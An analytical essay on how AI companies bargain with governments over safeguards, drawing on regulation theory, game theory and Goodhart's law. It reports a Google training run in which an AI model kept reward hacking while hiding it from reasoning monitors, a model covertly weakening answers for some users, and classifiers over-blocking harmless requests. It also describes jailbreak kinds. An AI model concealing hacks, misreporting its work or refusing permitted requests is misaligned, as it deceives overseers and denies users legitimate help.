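# Company safeguards as bargaining chips in negotiations with governments over AI deployment

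## What does a company trade when it offers a government a safeguard?

A safeguard is any measure that an artificial intelligence (AI) company takes to make its products less likely to cause harm. Companies block dangerous requests, forbid certain uses in their contracts, watch accounts for misuse, and sometimes give a powerful system to a few trusted customers before the public. They usually adopt safeguards for their own reasons, such as fear of lawsuits or concern for their users. But governments control things that AI companies want, and a safeguard becomes a bargaining chip when a company offers, changes or withholds it in exchange for one of those things.

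In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5, an AI model from the company Anthropic, and lifted them eighteen days later, after Anthropic had added a new filter. Officials can inspect a filter on the day a company announces it, but it takes much longer to find out whether fewer people are harmed, and sometimes nobody finds out. So a company and a government can both be satisfied with a deal whether or not it makes the product safer.

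### How the safeguards work

Deployment means making a model available for people to use, as Anthropic did when it opened Fable 5 to the public on its website. A company can deploy in stages. Anthropic built a second product, Claude Mythos 5, on the same underlying model but with fewer safeguards. As a safeguard, it gave access only to a small group of organisations that use the product to defend computer systems.

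Much of the bargaining of 2026 concerned classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that inspect requests or answers and block those they score as harmful. If someone asks Fable 5 to link several software flaws into a working attack, a classifier should stop the request, and a weaker model answers instead of Fable 5. A request to look for flaws in a program is harder to judge, because a defender and an attacker would word it the same way. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent. It calls this over-blocking a safety margin, and it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch.

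A safeguard with a wide margin produces false positives, which are harmless requests that it blocks, such as a programmer's request for help with an ordinary bug. False positives can greatly reduce a model's usefulness. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 answered 93.18% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, which put it in second place. When the testers counted blocked answers as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model to 94th.

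Anthropic explained in a later post on its cyber safeguards that it can widen or narrow the margin as it likes. A company under pressure in a negotiation can make a safeguard visibly stricter by moving a threshold, and users who are not part of the negotiation bear much of the burden.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail to block something they should. For example, a user might present a request for attack code as a routine review of their own software. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far they get. A minor one reaches only into the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune. If that is right, an official who hears that someone has got past a safeguard learns little without knowing which kind of jailbreak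 it was. Anthropic also points out that the industry has no agreed scale of severity and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. Companies and governments are therefore negotiating over safeguards without a shared way to measure them.

Developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that one failure does less damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth. A deal that strengthens one safeguard may therefore add a lot of protection or almost none, depending on what the others already catch.

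Some safeguards are documents, such as frontier safety frameworks, in which an AI developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A company might promise to test whether a new model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon and, if it can, to withhold the model until specified protections are in place. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, most without being legally required to. A California law, SB 53, now requires frameworks from large developers. Under that law, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims.

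### What each side holds

The government's bluntest form of leverage is control over market access, which it can exercise through export controls. The June controls barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two models even inside the United States. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it shut the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export control powers of this kind. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the controls by letter. When he withdrew them, he cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is the movement of a controlled product to people who should not have it.

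Governments can also set terms when they buy AI. They can open investigations and close them once a company changes its product, or threaten to legislate. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the US approach as a "shadow AI policy", in which the administration used export controls, voluntary testing and procurement guidelines company by company, with few published standards. This makes it hard for a company to know in advance which safeguard will be enough.

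The threat of a law gives a government leverage only to the extent that companies take it seriously, and in the autumn of 2026 the threat looked weak. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that technology executives were asking for rules while Congress and the president were in no hurry to write any. Two weeks later, the House Speaker promised "steady hands" on AI but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). There was still some threat, since Senator Mark Warner vowed to keep pushing his AI safety bill after a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

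A company negotiating with a government has the product, its own test results and most of the knowledge needed to interpret them. The US government catches up mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. If a model may be good at breaking into computer networks, for example, CAISI can test it before release and tell the rest of government what it found. Developers often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the model itself can do. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

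All of this depends on the companies' consent. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reported in May that no statute requires the testing, a company can withdraw whenever it likes, and CAISI can neither demand documents nor block a release. The article also predicted that companies would always know more about their models than the evaluators do, which seems likely given the resources on each side. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent director, and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally.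 Critics feared that this would mute unwelcome findings, while others hoped it would bring the center more money and attention.

Outside expertise is not fully separate from the companies either. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves don't make their analysis wrong, but a government that wants a second opinion on a safeguard has few people to ask.

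### Three kinds of trade

A company can add a safeguard to win a government's permission to deploy AI. The return of Fable 5 is the clearest recent example. The government wants protection against some misuse, and the company wants to sell. Because the safeguard exists on the day of the deal, evaluators can attack it and report how it held up, though they may not attack the right thing.

A company can also remove a safeguard to win a government contract, or lose business by refusing, when the safeguard prevents something the government wants to do. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. This kind of bargaining puts pressure on companies to weaken protections. The people the safeguard would have protected may have no part in the negotiation, and if the work is secret, they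 may never learn that it took place.

Finally, a company can promise a safeguard to avert a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) quotes Trump calling the accord "morally binding". The accord leaves open the possibility that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. A government cannot test such a promise on the day it is made, and in November the administration had still not said how it would monitor compliance.

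The evidence is mixed on whether companies make such promises to avoid regulation. The Next Web came close to saying they do when it described the CAISI agreements as proof of cooperation "offered in exchange for continued freedom to self-govern". But some of the executives had been asking for rules that same month, and Anthropic's June post called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. A company may sincerely want a law that also binds its rivals and still prefer a loose promise to a law that somebody else drafts. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. With so little prospect of a federal law, the signatories may have been seeking goodwill from an administration that had shown in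 June what it could do to a single company by letter.

### Four tests of whether a safeguard tracks risk

A safeguard is risk-tracking if it grows stronger where expected harm is greater and if adopting it lowers that harm. Expected harm combines how likely an injury is with how bad it would be, so a rare catastrophe can count for more than a common nuisance. Four questions help to establish whether a negotiated safeguard meets this standard:

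1. Would the firm have done it without the deal?
2. Did measured harm fall?
3. Did the harm merely move to another product or use?
4. Did the safeguard last once attention passed?

The question about the firm's own plans stops a government from taking credit for a safeguard that was coming anyway. A safeguard passes if, without the deal, the firm would not have adopted it or would have done so much later. Companies do restrict their products without a government deal. Fable 5, for example, launched with a limit on help for people developing advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the model gave these users deliberately weakened answers without telling them, and Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users were furious. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible (Willison, 2026). The September accord does poorly on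 this question, since the Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised them.

Of the four, actual harm is the hardest to measure. Car safety is an example of good evidence. A US agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and uses it to set standards, and road deaths help show whether the standards work. AI has no equivalent yet. The worst outcomes are, one hopes, so rare that the count may be zero both before and after a deal. Analysts then use substitutes, such as the share of attacks that a classifier blocks. Those numbers are useful, but they measure the safeguard's performance on a particular set of attacks, which the company has often chosen itself.

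A safeguard prevents less misuse than its block rate suggests if displacement occurs, meaning that blocked users get the same help elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a month try to get attack code from a model and a new classifier stops 90 of them. The company can truthfully report a 90% block rate. But if 80 of those 90 then get equally good code from a rival's model, the deal has kept only 10 people a month from getting it. Anthropic's own proposal for scoring jailbreaks uses a related idea called capability gain: a jailbreak scores low if weaker, widely available tools would have given the attacker the same thing. By that logic, blocking such a jailbreak is also worth little.

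A safeguard can change and still be durable. After launch, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests, and says it verified that the new version still generally caught harmful ones. If so, the safeguard improved even though it blocked less. A safeguard is not durable if its protection weakens, as when a company quietly narrows a filter a few months after officials have turned to other matters, or leaves it unchanged while attackers learn to get around it.

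A government can persuade a company to add a safeguard it had not planned without making anyone safer. Suppose officials are alarmed by a widely reported jailbreak, and a company that had thought it trivial builds a filter to block it only because of a deal with the government. If the jailbreak never gave attackers anything they lacked, the filter does not reduce harm. If it did, attackers may still find the same help elsewhere, and the company may drop the filter once customers complain about false positives.

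A safeguard can reduce harm even if the company adopted it under duress. A classifier blocks the same requests whether its maker installed it out of conscience or to get back on the market. Pressure can also make engineers prioritize a known weakness they had put off, and bring in outside testers whom the company would not have invited. Even if the company already planned to add a safeguard, a deal may bring it six months sooner and prevent any harm attackers would have done in that time.

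## What does responsive regulation theory say about bargaining over safety?

Inspectors of mines, factories and nursing homes were bargaining with companies over safety long before anyone did so over AI. Under responsive regulation theory, inspectors should start with persuasion and escalate to penalties only when a firm does not cooperate. The standard statement of the theory is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist. They wanted to end a long dispute between people who thought companies obey the law only under threat and people who thought persuasion works.

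Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in several industries, and he thought both camps were right about some managers some of the time. A nursing home owner who cared mainly about money would exploit an inspector who only ever used persuasion. An owner who cared about the residents took threats as an insult and became less willing to make voluntary improvements. Prosecuting every breach also leaves inspectors little time for inspections.

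The book repeats a rough estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked on US price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule and that 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would obey as long as they believed the government would punish the 5%. This is one official's impression, but if it is roughly right, the main benefit of punishing a firm that evades the rules is that most other firms keep obeying them.

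### The enforcement pyramid

An enforcement pyramid ranks a regulator's possible responses from persuasion at the base, which is used most often, to loss of licence at the top, which is used least. In Ayres and Braithwaite's example, an inspector first tries to persuade a firm to fix a problem. If that fails, the regulator escalates step by step to a warning letter, a fine, prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally its revocation. When the firm starts to comply, the regulator moves back down the pyramid and treats it as trustworthy again.

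The middle steps matter because regulators are seldom willing to use a drastic penalty. If a broadcasting regulator can only take a television station off the air, it will almost never do so, and the station knows it. A regulator that can only impose small fines won't deter violations that are profitable enough to be worth the fine.

The export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026 worked much like a licence suspension. Without a federal AI safety law, the US government had few smaller penalties to try first. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect a government in that position to swing between doing very little and doing a great deal.

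Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that the more severe the final sanction, the less often a regulator will need it. Their evidence is a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies. Some had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or keeping a new drug off the market, but hardly ever used them or prosecuted anyone. They call these agencies "benign big guns". But they admit that the data could not show whether these agencies got better results than the others, because an agency that never uses its powers may have frightened everyone into compliance or may have given up on enforcement.

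A regulator's leverage depends on the penalty firms believe they face. The book describes British water pollution inspectors who got cooperation by talking as if prosecution were inevitable and humiliating, even though they could expect courts to impose only trivial fines. Such a bluff fails once a company with good lawyers tests it.

### Why cooperation needs a future

The reasoning behind the pyramid comes partly from game theory. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz 1984) starts from a case in California, where a manufacturer and an air pollution agency agreed on a change to the production process instead of the scrubber that the rules required. The change cut pollution by more than the scrubber would have, and cost much less. But the agency risked the company exaggerating the reduction, and the company risked the agency accepting the new process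 and then demanding the scrubber as well.

Scholz treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The payoffs below are simpler than his and list the firm's points first and the government's second.

| | Government cooperates | Government penalises |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps its promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
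| **Firm cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two meet only once, both will cheat and get 1 point each. If they meet repeatedly, the government can play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the firm's previous move. A firm that cheats will then score fewer points in later rounds, which will deter it only if it cares enough about those rounds.

Let w be the value of the next round compared with the present one, so that at w = 0.9 a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point today. A firm that always cooperates gets 3 points a round. Its most tempting alternative is to cheat in one round and then make peace in the next by cooperating while the government retaliates, which earns 5 points and then 0. It can repeat this for ever, so it is enough to compare two rounds:

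- Cooperate twice: 3 + 3w
- Cheat, then make peace: 5 + 0w

These are equal when w is two thirds. Below that, the firm does better by cheating every other round. Cheating every round earns the firm 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, which beats cooperation only if w is below one half. So tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation only if the firm values the next round at least two thirds as much as the present one. The payoffs are symmetrical, so the same is true of the government.

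In Scholz's general formula, w must exceed both (t − r)/(r − s) and (p − s)/(t − p), where t is the payoff for cheating a cooperative partner, r for mutual cooperation, p for mutual conflict, and s for being the victim. Here those values are 2/3 and 1/4. With the costs he assigned to the California firm, the threshold is 0.5. He estimated w at about 0.8 for an average industrial corporation that was almost certain to meet its regulator again, so cooperation looked readily achievable.

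A short political horizon changes this by lowering w, which also depends on the chance of another round. If the same corporation sees only a three-in-four chance of dealing with this government again, its w falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and with the payoffs in the table it will cheat. An official who expects to leave office soon, or who wants something to announce before an election, may put even less weight on the future. In a one-off deal, w is zero. A known end date can be nearly as bad. Both sides expect cheating in the last round, so they have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

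The model also assumes that each side learns at the end of a round what the other did, which is a strong assumption for AI safeguards. If officials need three years to discover that a safeguard doesn't work, a round effectively lasts three years. A company that discounts at Scholz's rate would value the next round at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, which is again too low. Faster and better testing would therefore make promises more reliable even if the penalties stayed the same.

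Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails when a firm that cares only about profit meets a regulator only once. But a deal that looks like a one-off may not be, because the two sides may meet again over a different product and other companies are watching. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that fining one plant greatly increased the regulator's credibility with all the plants in its jurisdiction, and that the others responded nearly as strongly as the fined plant. An AI company that never expects to negotiate with a particular official again may still behave better because of how that official treated a competitor.

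Tit-for-tat has a further limitation when the possible harm is catastrophic. Scholz counts it as a strength that a persistent cheat can exploit the regulator only once. A government can tolerate one betrayal if it means a year of excess smoke from a firm, but it needs to start checking before the first betrayal if a model's missing safeguard could contribute to mass deaths.

### Cooperation and capture

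Repeated dealings make cooperation easier, but they also give a company time to win over its regulator. In the Australian study, agencies were less likely to prosecute if they oversaw few firms in a single industry, if the same inspectors kept visiting the same companies, and if many inspectors had come from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that you would expect this pattern whether the two sides had learned to cooperate or the companies had captured the agencies. The most advanced AI developers are few and deal repeatedly with a small pool of specialists, so cooperation and capture are likely to be hard to tell apart there too.

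Some capture is good on their account. When a firm is already cooperating, an agency that starts to care about its costs may stop making pointless demands, which leaves everyone better off. Harmful capture makes officials tolerate cheating.

Their remedy is tripartism, which brings a public interest group into the relationship between the firm and the regulator. The group gets all the information the regulator has and takes part in negotiations between the two. It can also take the firm to court if the regulator fails to act. In workplace safety, for example, an elected union representative walks round the factory with the inspector, attends the meeting afterwards and reads the report. If the inspector ignores a dangerous machine, the representative can bring a case against the firm.

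A company that wants officials to overlook a violation must then win over the group as well. This is harder if other groups can compete for the seat, because members who suspect their leaders of selling out can support a rival. Braithwaite later put this at the centre of the theory. *Responsive regulation*, on his website, warns that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation.

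One worry is that campaigners will prefer a public fight to a workable safeguard. Scholz later compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 US states and found that enforcement prevented fewer injuries where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that he measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and that poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. They also expect groups with real influence to become more pragmatic, because these groups would have results to show their members. That may be right, but Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case for tripartism as purely theoretical.

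### Letting the firm write the rules

A government that distrusts voluntary promises does not have to write every rule itself. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a second pyramid, for whole industries, that starts with self-regulation. If that fails, the government moves to enforced self-regulation, and only then to detailed rules of its own. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, had worked out this middle option ten years earlier. He divides the labour as follows:

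1. The company writes safety rules to suit its own operations.
2. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. The legislature sets minimum standards, and outsiders can comment.
3. A compliance group inside the company looks for breaches. If managers overrule it, its director must tell the regulator, and commits a crime by staying silent.
4. The regulator audits the compliance group, makes some spot checks of its own, and can prosecute the company for breaking the rules it wrote.

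AI companies already write their own rules in their frontier safety frameworks, but no US federal regulator has to approve them. Braithwaite would regard most of these frameworks as closer to voluntary self-regulation, which he expected to fail whenever safety cost a company more than it would gain from it in the long run.

Much of Braithwaite's evidence came from coal mining. In 1974, American underground mines had 0.75 deaths per thousand workers, and British ones had 0.19. Injury rates also varied widely between American companies. For every 200,000 hours worked in its underground mines, Westmoreland Coal had 21 injuries serious enough to make someone miss a working day, while United States Steel, with almost as many mines, had 3. Geology may explain some of that gap, but the difference still suggests that a company's own practices matter a great deal. Braithwaite proposed that regulators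 could reject any rules that seemed unlikely to make a company as safe as the safest large producers.

American mines were already using parts of Braithwaite's scheme. A 1977 law let a mine replace a federal standard with its own method if the method protected miners at least as well. Government officials had granted about 600 such requests, each taking them about three days of work. Mine operators also wrote their own plans for preventing roof falls, the leading cause of fatal accidents. At the Vanhoose Coal Company, a roof fall killed one miner and injured another after a company official had failed to follow the approved plan. A court sent the official to prison for sixty days. As far as Braithwaite knew, no other executive had gone to prison for breaking a rule that a company had written and a government had approved.

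Evidence from the mines was also somewhat reassuring about internal inspectors. Before each shift, specially designated miners looked for hazards and recorded them in a book that government inspectors could read. The miners still regularly recorded violations of the law. Government inspectors usually ignored violations that the mine had since corrected, so the company risked little by recording them honestly.

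This shows that a government can approve and enforce company rules at a bearable cost, but not that the rules saved lives, because Braithwaite does not compare accidents in mines that had their own rules with accidents in similar mines that followed the standard ones. One mining official told him that the last four major disasters could be traced to a weak plan. If so, safety depends heavily on whether the regulator can recognise a weak plan before approving it.

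Braithwaite lists eleven advantages of the scheme. Rules written for one company at a time can be short and specific, change quickly when someone discovers a new hazard, and allow better methods than the government had thought of. He also expected company rules to cover more dangers than official ones, and managers to feel more committed to them. Companies would follow one rulebook instead of two and pay for more of their own supervision.

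The remaining advantages concern enforcement. Insiders know where to look and can use methods that government inspectors cannot. One drug company manager, for example, slipped weak samples into his laboratory's work to see whether the staff would report them. Braithwaite expected companies to discipline more offenders as a result. Prosecutors would also win convictions more easily, because they could show a court clear rules and the compliance group's own report. Most managers would rather follow the group's advice than risk conviction.

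He also names nine weaknesses, and thinks he can answer most of them. Approving so many sets of rules would burden the regulator, but mining officials told him that most plans took only a couple of days, though an innovative one could take thirty. He thinks simpler rules would offset the delay and paperwork for companies. Companies might also find it easier to co-opt regulators in local negotiations, but he replies that protests by miners had forced officials to withdraw their approval of some roof plans. However, he would not allow negotiation over the maximum level of coal dust, and thinks a mine that could not meet the national limit should close.

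Three of the objections are that courts might refuse to treat private rules as law, that people might respect the law less if it differed from firm to firm, and that corporations might gain too much power over their employees. Braithwaite points to American courts that had already enforced such rules, and argues that minimum standards and a government veto would limit the other two dangers. Another objection is that executives often cannot make their own staff obey, but he thinks state backing would help them.

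He has no complete answer to the last two. Companies would write rules that let them evade the spirit of the law, and his only reply is that they do this with government rules too. No one can guarantee the compliance group's independence either. Its director can report directly to the chief executive and face prosecution for hiding violations, but managers who resent the group can still underfund it or make its members' working lives unpleasant. Both problems look serious for AI, where a regulator may struggle to tell whether a proposed test or filter threshold is demanding.

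### Has anyone tested the theory?

Many studies underlie the parts of responsive regulation, but Nielsen and Parker (2009) noted in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole. One difficulty is deciding what counts as responsive. The paper sets out two measurable versions. In the tit-for-tat version, the regulator matches its response to the firm's latest conduct. The other version draws on restorative justice, in which those responsible for a harm and those affected by it discuss how to repair it.

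Parker and Nielsen studied how businesses saw Australia's competition regulator and how they managed compliance. Businesses that saw the regulator as a threat managed compliance somewhat better, and those that saw it as both strong and fair also had better attitudes to compliance. This fits the theory, but only a minority of businesses thought the regulator was responsive. The study measured attitudes and management practices, and a company can have excellent procedures and still do harm, so the results don't settle whether responsive regulation makes people safer.

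A later review of the international literature, Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), was no more conclusive. It found that researchers still do not know whether the approach does better on average than the alternatives, or when it works best. A companion article, Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), warns that officials who use tit-for-tat without guidance or training may enforce the law inconsistently or favour some firms over others. This is an obvious danger when a government deals with AI companies one at a time and publishes few standards.

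### Objections and replies

Christine Parker raised a political objection in *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), which drew on the Australian regulator's campaign against price-fixing cartels. She argued that escalation works only if politicians and the public regard the offence as seriously wrong. Without that support, firms respond to severe punishment by lobbying against the regulator, and conclude from gentle treatment that the offence doesn't matter.

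Ayres and Braithwaite saw part of this problem. They suggest that a regulator with doubtful support should wait for a case where it has political backing, and then make sure to win. This helps its reputation but does little about violations in the meantime. Involving public interest groups may be a better answer, since they can build support for enforcement as well as watch the regulator.

In *Really Responsive Regulation*, Robert Baldwin and Julia Black (2007) argue that the theory concentrates too much on whether a firm is cooperative. They want regulators to respond also to how firms operate and think, the institutions around the regulator, how different regulatory tools work, and the regulator's own performance, and to adjust as any of these change. For instance, a friendly company may have misunderstood a risk, and the regulator can't learn from its goodwill that the rule itself is aimed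 at the wrong thing.

Ayres and Braithwaite could accept most of this, since they say in their book that the best strategy depends on context, culture and history. The harder question is how much complexity a regulator can handle. Tit-for-tat works partly because firms can easily see what the regulator is doing. If officials weigh half a dozen other considerations, a company may struggle to predict what will happen if it cheats.

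In *Rewards and Regulation* (2002), Braithwaite himself later argued that punishment is more useful in regulation than rewards for good behaviour, because firms that can earn favours from a regulator tend to start gaming it. In many AI bargains, a company adds a safeguard to earn a reward of this kind, such as a contract or permission to sell.

### When should bargaining make people safer?

If the theory is right, bargaining has the best chance of improving safety when a company and a government expect to deal with each other for years and can soon find out whether the other has kept its word. The government needs penalties it is willing to use for small breaches as well as large ones, and needs to ease off when the company complies. Someone outside the deal should be able to see the evidence and challenge it.

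AI companies and governments meet some of these conditions. A leading developer will probably release many more models, so it has reason to care about its next negotiation. After June 2026, it also had little reason to doubt that the US government could hurt it. The other conditions are harder to meet. Officials may not learn for years whether a safeguard works, and federal testing depends on the companies' consent. Public interest groups have no right to see the test results or take part in the talks.

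Scholz also assumes, at least initially, that the regulator cares only about the benefits of compliance to society, less the cost of enforcement. In his example, the regulator wants less pollution, so cooperating with it means cleaner air. But tit-for-tat works equally well for a government with other aims. If officials mainly want a safeguard they can announce, companies will learn through repeated bargaining to supply one. And if a defence ministry wants a company to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons, a credible threat and a long relationship will make the ministry more likely to succeed.

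## Why might a negotiated safeguard drift away from the risk?

Officials who care only about safety can still negotiate a safeguard that does little to improve it, because they see less of the product than the company does and the company has other uses for its money. Researchers who study employment contracts, monetary policy, civil rights law, auditing and pollution have described five ways this can happen, and each would leave different evidence for an investigator to find.

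### Effort moves to what the regulator can see

Teachers who are paid for their pupils' test scores have a reason to neglect whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity or clear writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses this example to introduce a model of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The employer pays a bonus for measured results, and the worker decides how much attention to give each task. In the simplest case, the worker doesn't mind which task an hour goes to, so they put every hour into the task that pays best.

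An employer who wants both tasks done may therefore do better by paying a fixed wage, as long as people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this can be true even when the employer has a good, objective measure of results and workers respond strongly to pay. A strong response makes the problem worse, because workers shift more of their attention away from the unmeasured task.

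For an AI company, a government's approval can work like the bonus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each incident involving a product does $1 million of harm, and that the company bears 30% of this through lawsuits and lost customers. Approval is worth $50 million to the company, so raising the chance of approval by one percentage point is worth $0.5 million. The company has $1 million to spend, either on behaviour that the government tests or on behaviour that it doesn't.

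| $1m spent on | Incidents averted | Harm the company avoids paying for | Value of a better chance of approval | Return to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested behaviour | 1 | $0.3m | $2.5m (5 points) | $2.8m |
| Untested behaviour | 4 | $1.2m | $0 | $1.2m |

The company funds the tested behaviour, although funding the untested one would avert four times as much harm. If approval had not been at stake, the company would have compared $0.3 million with $1.2 million and chosen the untested behaviour. The public therefore suffers three more incidents than it would have without the government's test.

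Two changes would lead the company to spend on the untested behaviour instead. If the company bears a share s of the harm, tested spending is worth s + 2.5 to it and untested spending is worth 4s, in millions of dollars, so it switches once s is above about 83%. That would take very strict liability law. The government could instead make unannounced checks on behaviour outside its published test. These checks need to close a gap of $1.6 million, so $1 million of untested spending would have to earn more than 3.2 points of approval. That is less than the 5 points for tested spending because untested spending already saves the company more in harm.

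The company would also choose the untested behaviour without any prompting if the approval were worth less than $18 million. In this example, a larger reward gives the company a stronger incentive to direct its effort towards the test, so a government would not get the most serious safety work by offering the largest reward.

The example assumes that the company has to choose between tested and untested work. Untested spending returns $1.2 million for every $1 million, so a company with enough money and engineers would do both, but skilled staff and the weeks before a launch are usually scarce. Rewarding the tested work may also improve the untested work, because engineers who build a better classifier against software attacks may learn something they can use against biological misuse.

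A test can also be worth having even if it is poorly targeted. Suppose the company bore only 20% of the harm. Spending on safeguards the test doesn't cover would return the company $0.8 million for each $1 million, so it would spend nothing on them, with or without a deal. Nor would it fund the tested behaviour without the test. The government's test would therefore avert one incident without displacing other safeguards.

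If effort does shift in this way, performance on the government's tests should improve after a deal while performance elsewhere stalls or gets worse, and the gap should be widest where approval is worth most. Checking this requires measuring behaviour that the government's tests don't cover.

### The measure itself goes bad

In the teachers' case, the test may still accurately measure what it covers. The British economist Charles Goodhart described a different problem in 1975, when writing about monetary policy. He argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

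Before a deal, the share of known jailbreaks that a filter stops may be a fair guide to how well it will stop new ones. Once approval depends on that share, the company can train the filter on the known jailbreaks until it recognises their wording. The share then rises, but attackers who use different wording get through as easily as before. Banks have a similar reason to prefer models that produce low risk estimates when their own models determine how much capital they must hold.

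Goodhart's law, as usually stated, is too strong, because some measures are hard to improve without improving what they measure. A mining company can hide a few injuries, but it will struggle to report fewer deaths unless fewer miners die. The law is most likely to hold when a company can improve the number much more easily than it can reduce the harm, and this is probably true of many tests of AI safeguards.

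Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from AI training. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In one small training run, a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but solutions that looked like hacks became 26% more common. The share of hacks in which the model didn't mention the shortcut rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run (results quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

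An overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking while it was getting worse. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, so the penalty probably caused them to fall. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the announcement of the model, gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The penalised run was not part of any model that Google sells, and a company is not a language model, but a regulator that punishes companies for every problem they record should expect something similar. American mine inspectors avoided this by ignoring violations that a mine had recorded and already corrected.

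### Offices and policies come to count as compliance

Symbolic compliance means adopting policies and offices that show commitment to a rule without changing what the firm does. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the idea by studying American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The act banned discrimination but did not specify how employers had to comply. In response, employers wrote equal opportunity policies, opened offices to administer them and set up grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to one another as legal requirements, and firms copied them.

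Edelman and four colleagues examined 1,024 federal court decisions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated such policies and procedures as evidence of compliance, without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the law's meaning came partly from the organisations it regulated. This can happen without anyone being cynical. A personnel manager may sincerely believe in the grievance procedure, and a judge who has seen one at every respectable company may reasonably think that a careful employer has one.

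Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, gives a more suspicious account. Like a contract, a law cannot cover every situation, so part of its meaning has to be settled later, while officials implement and enforce it. Businesses take part in that stage, and so do the lawyers and other professionals who sell compliance services. Businesses want cheap protection from liability, and the professionals want companies to need more compliance programmes. Krawiec thinks supporters of negotiated regulation underestimate how far these groups can change a rule's meaning after everyone has agreed to it.

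By then, American law in areas from the environment to health care reduced or removed a company's liability if it had an "effective" internal compliance programme. Courts and agencies had little information about which programmes were effective, so a company could often reduce its liability with a programme that merely looked effective. Krawiec found little evidence that these programmes reduce misconduct and a growing body of evidence that they don't.

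That evidence is hard to interpret. A good compliance office may find and report more violations than a bad one, which would make the good office look useless. Companies in trouble are also more likely to set up a compliance office. Still, governments were granting a large legal benefit for compliance offices when nobody had shown that they worked.

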